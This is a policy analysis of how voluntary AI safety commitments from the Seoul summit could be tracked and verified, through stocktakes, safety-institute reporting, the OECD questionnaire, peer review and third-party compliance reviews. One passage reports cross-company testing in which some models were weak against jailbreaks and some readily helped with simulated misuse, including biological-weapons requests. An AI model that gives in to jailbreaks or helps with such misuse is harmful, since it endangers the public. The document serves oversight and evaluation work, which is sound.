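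A host might not object to giving up an hour of its summit for a review of earlier pledges. Switzerland first expressed interest in hosting at Bletchley Park. Its ministries budgeted 130,000 francs for the campaign to secure the summit, and the papers mention rival candidates. The Emirates want to host in 2028, and Japan has also expressed interest. Because there are more candidates than summits, hosting could probably come with a modest condition. The time to impose one is the handover, when the outgoing host is choosing its successor and the candidates are trying to please it. India could have asked Switzerland to open its summit with the review, and Switzerland can ask the Emirates to do the same.

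A condition of that kind can still lapse after one summit, because each host would have to impose it on the next. A small permanent unit would protect it better, and could be much weaker than the one Oxford proposes. It would need the right to send out the forms, compile the answers and publish them on a fixed date. The host would still control the agenda. If it refused to give the review a session, the unit would still publish the answers, and people would notice the missing session.

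Even under Oxford's stronger version, a host could hold the session and keep its findings out of the final text. A committee of leading AI countries would decide the agenda on advanced AI, but hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables".

Money is a minor obstacle to creating the secretariat that the summits lack. The Swiss ministries put the cost of Britain's summit at about 43 million francs and of France's at about 11 million, and a few permanent staff would cost far less. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, argues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that without a coordinating body there is no predictable continuity from one host to the next.

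### Two partial trials

The closest thing to a stocktake of the Seoul commitments was a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, less than three months before the commitments were due. The UK's safety institute and GovAI hosted it, and companies shared detailed updates on their frameworks. Dennis and colleagues call the conference an additional checkpoint, but GovAI was assessing an event it had co-hosted. They also don't name the companies that reported or the ones that were behind.

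A checkpoint before the deadline is a good idea in principle because it lets companies compare drafts and warns the slow ones while they can still act. The conference may have contributed to the cluster of frameworks in early 2025, but the approaching deadline explains it just as well. The conference did not get the remaining companies to publish. An event for people already writing frameworks may help them most, but a stocktake has to reach the others.

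The second, more recent attempt came after the Delhi summit, when the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its *Building Momentum* says that "we must be able to clearly state what was agreed upon" at each summit, and where implementation stands. The group planned to use two UN-linked meetings in 2026 to reflect on past achievements, and to hold regular calls from that spring to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

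The announcement shares some faults with the pledges it is supposed to track. It includes no publication date, format or criteria for progress. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership, which would do the tracking, and all five are Seoul signatories. Those ties give it access that a watchdog like the Midas Project lacks, but also a reason to soften its criticism. Neither would matter much if it published a plain table of what each signatory had done, since anyone could check it.

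### Nuclear security

The closest precedent among governments is the series of Nuclear Security Summits that Barack Obama began in Washington in 2010. Three more followed, in Seoul, The Hague and, in 2016, Washington again. Like the AI summits, they were not based on a treaty. Leaders brought voluntary national promises to secure or get rid of material that terrorists could use in a bomb, and their governments submitted progress reports at later summits.

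The governments wrote these reports themselves and decided how much detail to give, and no official body verified them. Outside analysts did some checking. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American nonprofits, judged in 2012 that countries had completed about 80% of the national commitments they had made two years earlier. In 2016 the White House put the figure for the first three summits at nearly three-quarters.

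These numbers are much better than those for the Seoul commitments, and in some cases countries do seem to have timed their work to the next summit. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the 2012 summit, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the leaders met.

But the completion rate makes the method look more effective than it was. Governments chose their own promises, and some promised things they were already doing. The United States also helped pay for and carry out many of the removals, so reluctant governments got assistance as well as scrutiny. That kind of assistance wouldn't help with a company that doesn't want to publish a safety framework, because a lack of money or transport isn't what stops it.

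The nuclear series had no secretariat either, but President Obama cared about the subject for eight years, and his officials kept working on it whether the host was South Korea or the Netherlands. The summits stopped when he left office. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American nonprofit, scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material, and in 2020 it found that improvement had slowed markedly since 2018. The end of the summits may not be the reason, but one would expect such a slowdown if they had been contributing to the improvement. No leader has given the AI summits similar sustained support. Rishi Sunak, who started them, was out of office within nine months of the first one at Bletchley Park.

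### Climate

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is the other precedent and the source of the word "stocktake". Each country reports every two years on its emissions and its progress towards its own target, and technical experts review the report but can't penalise anyone. Every five years, a global stocktake assesses whether all the countries together are on course, without rating them individually.

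The first global stocktake concluded in Dubai in December 2023, after about two years of collecting and assessing evidence. Governments accepted that the world was not on track and called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. The United Arab Emirates, a large oil exporter, had a good deal of influence over the final text as host, but it couldn't have left the stocktake out, because the treaty fixes the year and a permanent secretariat in Bonn organises the work. This is a good illustration of what a secretariat would add to the AI summits, particularly as the Emirates are due to host after Switzerland.

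The stocktake's effect on countries' behaviour is harder to judge. It was meant to inform the next round of national targets, due by 10 February 2025, which happened to be the day the Seoul pledge fell due. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found that 13 of 195 countries met the deadline, so even an elaborate public review backed by a treaty did not get most governments to submit on time. Many more submitted targets later that year, but nobody knows what they would have offered without the stocktake.

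The AI summits could also make the mistake of copying only the collective review from this arrangement. A collective review of the Seoul commitments would find that most signatories had published frameworks, and might well describe that as encouraging. Companies and hosts would be comfortable with it, but it would put no pressure on the signatories that hadn't published one. The nuclear reports were cruder, but each one named a country, and that feature is worth keeping.

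There is also a little experimental evidence. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations*, had groups of players choose a shared target, pledge individual contributions towards it and then decide how much to pay. Some groups also reviewed one another's behaviour. The review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it made little difference to what they paid. Playing a laboratory game for small sums is very different from running a company with a reputation and customers. A review also couldn't inflate the Seoul pledges, which already exist, but it could inflate the next set. That is a further reason to follow GovAI's advice and deal with the old promises first.

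### Geneva

Swiss planners have heard the case for a stocktake at least twice. On 6 May 2026 the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held, with BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, an online workshop on the 2027 summit. More than 65 people took part, in regional groups. One of the workshop's four questions was what would make summit commitments meaningful.

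Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants wanted a public register of commitments with a named owner and a timeline for each, reviews between summits and some form of independent monitoring. The North American group wanted annual reviews with structured procedures, like the initiative's own scheme for its member companies, but thought a simple tracker was a more achievable start. The Asian group made perhaps the most practical suggestion, that anyone proposing a summit session should have to say in advance who would own any resulting commitment and how others would review it. This would take almost no effort, and it would settle both questions before there are signatories who might take offence.

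The other occasion was a consultation a month earlier, which produced GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate its round table of 42 people, and another 52 people or organisations sent in substantive answers. The paper's thirteenth recommendation is that Switzerland set up a follow-up mechanism before the summit, so that the outcomes outlast the event. This timing is sensible, since a host has far more influence before its summit than after it. But the recommendation concerns what Geneva produces, and a mechanism built only for that would not cover the Seoul commitments. Some participants in the May workshop asked whether Geneva would track progress on these older pledges and carry them forward.

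Swiss officials have sent friendly but vague signals. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Ambassador Thomas Schneider promised in February 2026 that Switzerland would build on the outcomes of the four earlier summits. BAKOM told the May workshop that it wanted to give the series' outcomes continuity and was considering how to institutionalise the summits without duplicating the UN's work. That goes further than anything France or India is known to have offered. But Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said in July that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

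The plans published so far for the 2027 Geneva summit include no stocktake. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes two priorities, using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe, and a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. It doesn't mention the pledges from earlier summits. The draft budget of December 2025 had no line for anything after the closing session. It came to 5.4 million francs including the reserve, of which 375,000 was for lunches and coffee, 305,000 for branding and 85,000 for the working groups that would prepare the content. That draft is a year old, and the estimate has since risen to nearly 6 million, according to ICTjournal. Officials could still do some follow-up without a separate line, because the ministries planned to cover staff from their ordinary budgets.

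Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and fourteen colleagues proposed a motion in parliament for the government to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement about severe AI risks. The government partly shares the concern but opposed the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A stocktake would require much less of the government, since it needs no treaty or new promises. But for companies to report by the end of March, BAKOM would have to settle the questions and send out the forms within the first few weeks of 2027.

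## Reporting to safety institutes or an international body

A stocktake can use only what companies publish, and paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments lets them withhold details that a reviewer would often want. For example, a company can withhold a full description of how it guards its model weights, since publishing one would help thieves. Several groups have therefore proposed that signatories report to a government body, usually a safety institute, that can read such material in confidence.

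### The opening in paragraph VII

The Seoul text already provides for reporting to a body of this kind. In AGORA's copy, companies should share what they can't publish with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The text doesn't specify who appoints the body. The most natural reading is that each government chooses one for the companies based in its country, but several governments could choose the same one by letter, without renegotiating the commitments. The weak point is "as appropriate", because a company could decide that reporting wasn't appropriate.

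Two days after the companies made their commitments, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, wrote in *Seoul's Global AI Summit* (2024) that governments would have to assess the commitments and be willing to tell companies when they fell short. Just before the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute asked governments, in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), to set clear standards by which safety institutes would audit the companies in their jurisdiction. It wanted the United States in particular to monitor its companies' compliance and put pressure on those that fell behind.

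Neither group specified what companies should report. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives the most detailed answer in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025).

### What a company would file, and when

Belfield starts from the promise in paragraph I to assess risks before and during training. He notes that, until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it. He lists eight things a company could report before starting a large training run.

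| Filed before training | What a government could do with it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Have testers ready when training ends | Undecided |
| Computing power to be used | Estimate how capable the model will be | Undecided |
| Description of the training data | Look for warning signs, such as biological sequence data | Undecided |
| Expected capability, and any risk threshold it may approach | Prepare, and compare the forecast with the result | Undecided |
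| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company can keep its promise in paragraph IV | Public, except for details that expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Confirm that nobody is training a model in secret | Undecided, but only the government where publishing full details would create a risk |
| Security measures | Judge the danger of theft or sabotage | Public assurance, with details for the government |
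| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Check later that the tests took place | Public |

In the five undecided rows, Belfield sets the public benefit against the company's wish to keep commercially sensitive information from competitors, but does not say which should prevail. Whoever drafts the form would have to decide this for each row.

Some of the entries overlap, which makes false ones easier to spot. Suppose a company reports a cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that reported 100 days on this cluster but only 10²⁶ operations would have some explaining to do, because at that rate it would finish in about a month. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the kind an institute would do.)

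The institute would review the file again when training ended, to compare the model with the company's forecast, and once more at release. By then it could check whether the outside testers got the time and support the company had promised them.

Belfield expects companies to complain about the burden of reporting. He replies that they already hold all this information and that writing it down costs little compared with the training run. That seems right. He also thinks competition law shouldn't prevent the reporting, since the companies would be informing a government or the public rather than a select group of rivals.

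A more serious weakness is that the schedule assumes training has a beginning and an end. A company that keeps training a model after releasing it, or improves it mainly by giving it better tools, might have no new run to report. Requiring a new report for any model more capable than the company's previous best would close most of that gap.

### Who else would hear about it

The institute in the company's home country would read the whole file. Other institutes would need to know much less, perhaps only that a powerful model is in training, when it will be ready for testing and which thresholds it may reach. A company would accept this more readily than having its security arrangements shared among ten governments, some of which are trying to promote its competitors.

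The British and American institutes set a precedent for closer cooperation in 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) argues that these tests show public bodies can audit models and share information with each other, though the tests involved only two friendly governments and two willing companies.

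The public should at least get a list of which companies filed and when. Belfield suggests that a company publicly state whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and privately tell the government which of five security levels, defined by the research organisation RAND, it has reached. An institute could then publicly confirm that the two statements match. Without that, people outside government would have to trust the company. The Future of Life Institute proposes that safety institutes publish quarterly reports on their findings, which could include these confirmations.

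### Receiving, judging and acting

A safety institute needs no new law if it only receives reports. The government gets early warning, and a company that wants to mislead it has to put something false in writing. But a company that files a bad report, or none, faces no consequences unless someone makes that public.

In a stronger version, the institute would publish a finding on whether each company had kept its commitments. Britain's institute has been cautious about anything resembling a seal of approval. Scholefield and colleagues quote its view that tests cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", because nobody can be confident from tests that a system is safe. A finding on compliance can claim less than a certification of safety. An institute could state that a company ran the tests it had listed before release and that the results were below the company's own threshold,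 though both could be true of a dangerous model. Readers would probably miss the distinction between compliance and safety, and the company would have little reason to explain it, so the institute would have to do so in each finding.

The strongest version gives institutes power to stop a company. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, they would become independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

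- A developer would need a *training licence* for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. To get one, it would submit plans for reducing risk that match its Seoul commitments, including how it would shut a system down.
- A data centre or cloud provider would need a *compute licence* above 10¹⁷ operations a second, and would have to know who its customers were.
- Anyone building on a licensed model would need an *application licence*, which would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

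The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and prosecute developers. Among other things, it would ban outright AI that surpasses humans at general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The second threshold looks too low. A single modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a university computing centre with about a hundred of them would need a licence.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty instead. Institutes would set a threshold of computing power and test every model above it during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The paper's summary gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development, but the detailed recommendations leave enforcement to governments, which is more realistic.

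Under the proposed treaty, the institutes would set the threshold. Thresholds in the earlier proposals that the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. The paper also acknowledges that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. Both this plan and ControlAI's would turn the Seoul promises into legal duties, but the institutes that would enforce them currently have no power to do so.

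### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's institute is the best equipped to read the reports. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers moved its focus towards national security and crime. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do. They also warn against overstretching those staff, and reading twenty companies' reports would add considerably to their work. Henry de Zoete, the former summit negotiator, is now one of its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter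 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

But the institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it can't compel a company to hand over a model or a document. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The government had tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

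The UK institute also has no domestic signatories. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent, Google, made the commitments. Most of the reports would go to Washington.

| Home country | Signatories | Institute in the international network |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Yes |
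| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | Yes |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | Not among the founders |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Not among the founders |

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the institute signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the president's AI plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*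 reports that the institute had completed more than 40 assessments by then and that companies take part voluntarily.

The US centre for AI safety is less suitable as a judge. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the same Associated Press story reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

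The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. If all eleven American signatories filed reports with the centre, the public might not find out.

The international network of safety institutes is another possible channel for reports. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with institutes or similar bodies from nine countries and the EU, and agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance and to share information and tools. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name more accurately describes what members do, but a body devoted to measurement is less likely to volunteer to check whether companies keep their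 promises.

China and the Emirates were not founding members of the network, and neither had joined the agreement among governments that preceded it, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China has since set up an AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together Chinese research bodies and represents them abroad. It could perhaps receive reports, though it isn't a government testing institute like Britain's. Four of the six signatories that METR lists as having no safety framework are Chinese or Emirati, so reporting through the network's institutes would work least well for the companies with the worst record.

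### Would judging companies cost an institute its access?

The main objection to a public finding is that companies would stop cooperating. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the British institute's status as a trusted, independent technical body. Engineers who now discuss a model's weaknesses freely with the British institute's testers might bring a lawyer if those testers could publish a verdict on the company. Models could then be tested less thoroughly, even though the public would see the verdicts.

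The institute's access to models has been fragile. At Bletchley Park, four large developers agreed to let it test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which cites Politico. Access later improved, and in July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent frontier models before release, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

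Eleven weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

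Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the United States had changed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models.

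The British institute doesn't publish findings on whether companies keep their summit pledges, but that did not protect its access. This weakens the objection, though it doesn't refute it, because an institute that can lose access over politics in Washington might lose it more often if it also annoyed the companies.

It would be better to split the work. The institute could keep testing models and reading files, while another office published the list of who had filed and any findings on compliance. The Tony Blair Institute's plan is partly similar, since it would have the British institute support outside assessments of developers' safety practices without regulating anyone. Companies would still know where the evidence came from, but their engineers would not be talking to the person who writes the compliance findings.

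The risk also varies by company. An institute doesn't lose access to models by naming a company that has never given it one. A simple public list of missing reports would mostly affect such companies, because those that already submit models for testing would find the form easy to fill in.

A law could make the institute permanent without giving it the power to demand reports. ControlAI's brief for British politicians cites the government's promise to put the institute on a statutory footing as support for making it a regulator. But according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the promise was meant to strengthen voluntary collaboration with developers.

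### The OECD's questionnaire

An international body could receive reports from companies whose own country has no suitable institute, and no single government could suppress those reports. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments declare their nuclear material to that agency, and its inspectors can check the declarations because governments accepted inspections in binding agreements. Without similar agreements, an AI agency would receive only the information companies chose to send.

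The OECD already runs a system of that modest kind. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after talks that began at their Hiroshima summit. Its eleven points overlap substantially with the Seoul commitments. On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code.

Companies answer a common questionnaire in seven parts. Four cover how they identify risks, how they manage those risks and keep their systems secure, what they publish about their models, and how they govern themselves and handle incidents. The other three cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and the use of AI for social benefit. The OECD publishes the answers online and asks companies to update them every year.

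Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in spring 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. METR lists six Seoul signatories as having no framework, and none of them filed, although the questionnaire is open to companies from outside the G7. As with the Seoul deadline, the companies that took part were already publishing.

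The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company that stops filing faces no penalty. OECD analysts reviewed the first twenty reports in September 2025 and found that companies were using increasingly varied methods to assess risk, and that technical tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside the largest technology firms. The analysts didn't grade the companies. Their review is useful for learning what companies say they do, but it is not evidence that the practices exist or work, because it relied on the companies' own accounts.

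The questionnaire has two further gaps as a check on the Seoul commitments. Its questions cover practices in general, so a company could answer all of them without mentioning that it had loosened a threshold since the previous year. And because the answers are published, companies will leave out the sensitive details that were the reason for involving safety institutes.

The OECD has the permanent staff, common reporting form and public archive that the summits lack, and duplicating them would be wasteful. Its members could agree to add a page of questions on the Seoul commitments to the form. A company would mark any answer it had shortened for security or commercial reasons and send the full version to the safety institute in its home country. The institute would then confirm to the OECD that it had received the full answer and that the public version was consistent with it.

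That would take some diplomacy but no treaty. It would also require the American centre to be willing to confirm answers publicly, since more than half of the signatories would send their full answers there. The Chinese and Emirati signatories could fill in the public page, but nobody would confirm what they wrote unless their governments appointed someone to read their full answers.

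## Review by peers and by outside assessors

The OECD publishes companies' answers without checking them, and a safety institute that judged companies might lose access to their models. So someone else may have to do the judging. Governments could review one another, companies could review one another, or an independent body could review the companies.

Researchers have published a detailed plan for independent review, and this year Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. The two companies have also tested each other's models once. Peer review among governments is well established in other fields, but nobody appears to have worked out how it would apply to AI summit pledges.

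### Governments reviewing governments

The closest proposal predates the first summit. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI developers. They modelled it partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The organisation would check countries against agreed regulatory standards, but governments have made hardly any summit pledges that an assessor could check.

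The FATF's standards aren't a treaty, which makes its methods relevant to a series of summits that has no treaty either. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies apply the same method to most other countries. A "mutual evaluation" goes roughly like this:

1. *Questionnaire.* About six months before the visit, the country explains in writing how its laws meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations.
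2. *Visit.* A handful of officials from other countries, usually a mix of lawyers, financial supervisors and police, spend about two weeks there with FATF staff. They interview ministries, prosecutors and banks.
3. *Ratings.* The team gives one of four grades for each recommendation and, separately, for each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the country actually convicts money launderers. The country comments on the draft, and experts from outside the team check that the grading is consistent with other reports.
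4. *Plenary.* The members debate the report. They decide by consensus, but one country's objection isn't normally enough to block a finding. The FATF then publishes the report.
5. *Follow-up.* The country reports back on its weaknesses, more often if its results were poor.
6. *Public listing.* If serious weaknesses remain, the FATF can put the country on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary of it.

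The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries complied satisfactorily with its recommendations on paper, up from 36% ten years earlier. Results in practice were much worse. For example, only 9% of countries were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. Governments know what the assessors will ask, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it. A review that graded only the text of AI safety frameworks would probably find the same sort of progress.

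The effect of the review is also hard to separate from the effect of the list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster, and she attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors.

The evaluation of the United States, the FATF's most powerful member, is perhaps the most relevant to AI. In 2016 the FATF gave the country its lowest grade on company ownership, because people could set up American companies without telling the authorities who owned them. The review may well have helped to bring about the law that Congress enacted at the start of 2021, which required companies to report their owners. The FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, within weeks of a new administration taking office, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement, which undid most of the change.

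For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a review of how each government deals with the companies based in its country. Assessors could ask whether the government has named a body to receive the details that companies withhold under paragraph VII, whether it has ever requested those details, and whether it has contacted the companies that missed the Paris deadline. Officials from Britain, Japan or Singapore could do this without seeing any trade secrets, because they would be examining the government, not the companies.

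The difficulty is that the obligations would be lopsided. Every FATF member has banks, so every reviewer expects to be reviewed too. The Seoul signatories are based in only six countries, so most governments at the summits would only be reviewers. The United States didn't sign even the loosely worded Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, and it is hard to imagine it agreeing to peer review, or China accepting foreign officials' questions about Zhipu. If South Korea, Canada and France volunteered, the review would cover four signatories, including Mistral, so even this small version might be worth having.

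### Companies reviewing companies

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access through its standard API, with some of the extra safeguards switched off. Both published their results in August.

In many of its tests, Anthropic put a model into a simulated high-stakes situation and observed what it did over a long conversation. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying it compared findings because there are too many possible scenarios for any one team to explore.

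OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic found o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons.

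Each company published results that partly favoured its rival. This is some evidence against the worry that companies would go easy on each other, but it comes from a single exercise that both had volunteered for.

The exercise tested the companies' models. Neither company examined the other's risk thresholds, security for model weights or process for deciding whether to release a model, so the results don't show whether either had kept the Seoul commitments. The tests also covered only models that were already public, and the results were partly out of date when published because OpenAI had since released GPT-5.

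Nobody seems to have turned this kind of joint testing into a scheme for checking summit pledges. In such a scheme, competitors may want to find fault with each other, and they may stop cooperating for unrelated reasons. Around the time the results of the joint tests came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of use. An OpenAI co-founder said this was unrelated to the tests, but a company that can shut out its reviewer after a quarrel has too much control over the review. Reviewers drawn from several companies, with access agreed in advance, would be harder to shut out.

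Trade secrets are a bigger problem. To check paragraph IV, a reviewer would need to see test results on unreleased models and the discussions about what to do with them, which no company will show a rival. The companies could instead show this material to one outside body that reviews all of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR first wrote private reports for the companies, then a public one containing what they had agreed to disclose. The public report gave readers a comparison of the four companies without any of them having to show its secrets to the others.

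An intermediary would also help with competition law. Companies that tell each other when they plan to release a model, or agree to hold one back, could breach it. Reporting past conduct to a third party that publishes only its findings is much less risky, and companies could ask a competition authority for its view beforehand.

The remaining objection is that a company might review others leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment. The American nuclear industry offers some reassurance. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the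 political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with improving safety. He thinks it worked partly because everyone feared that another accident would ruin the whole industry, and partly because a government regulator backed it.

AI companies may share some of that fear after this year's security incidents. But they compete for the same customers, whereas the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories and had little to gain from a neighbour's embarrassment. AI companies also have no regulator comparable to the nuclear one. An outside reviewer looks like the better choice for checking summit pledges.

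### How an outside review would work

The most detailed plan is *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025), by Aidan Homewood and thirteen co-authors. In these reviews, an independent body assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper treats the quality of the framework, which it calls adequacy, as a separate question, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper was written.

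Homewood and his co-authors describe three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is meant to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also records of day-to-day practice and the technical systems |
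| Standard | The framework as written | The framework turned into a short list of checks | The framework turned into a full list of checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
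| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version might help a company's managers, but it would be nearly useless for holding a signatory to a pledge. A company could fail its review and then announce, truthfully, that an accounting firm had reviewed it. To be useful at a summit, a review would have to produce at least a public result and a date.

Every version includes an accounting firm because the Big Four carry out compliance work in many industries and are used to handling secrets. They know little about frontier AI, however. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have that expertise but had never done a compliance review, so the paper suggests pairing them with an accounting firm. One of its authors works at METR, so the paper isn't entirely disinterested on this point. It also considers law firms,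 which can keep findings confidential under legal privilege. A company might like that, but it would defeat the purpose of a public check.

Wording also matters when reviewers turn a framework into a list of checks. A reviewer who asked Anthropic for dated records would have found the round of evaluations that finished three days late. No such check is possible when a company writes only that it "may" consult outside experts. One proposal is to replace such clauses with conditions, so that a specified event obliges the company to consult someone. Until companies do this, it would still be useful for a reviewer to publish that it couldn't determine whether a company complied.

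Companies have to pay a fee for a review, and it also takes up the time of managers who negotiate terms, staff who sit for interviews and lawyers who watch which documents leave the building. Some of this burden is the same whatever the size of the company, so it would be harder for Cohere to bear than for Google. Reviewers could also leak information. Researchers found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive papers in a reading room.

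Employees might not speak freely to reviewers because they fear retaliation or worry that an admission could later be used in court. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would help with the fear of retaliation but do little about the legal worry, since claimants would look for a written finding that the company knew about a danger.

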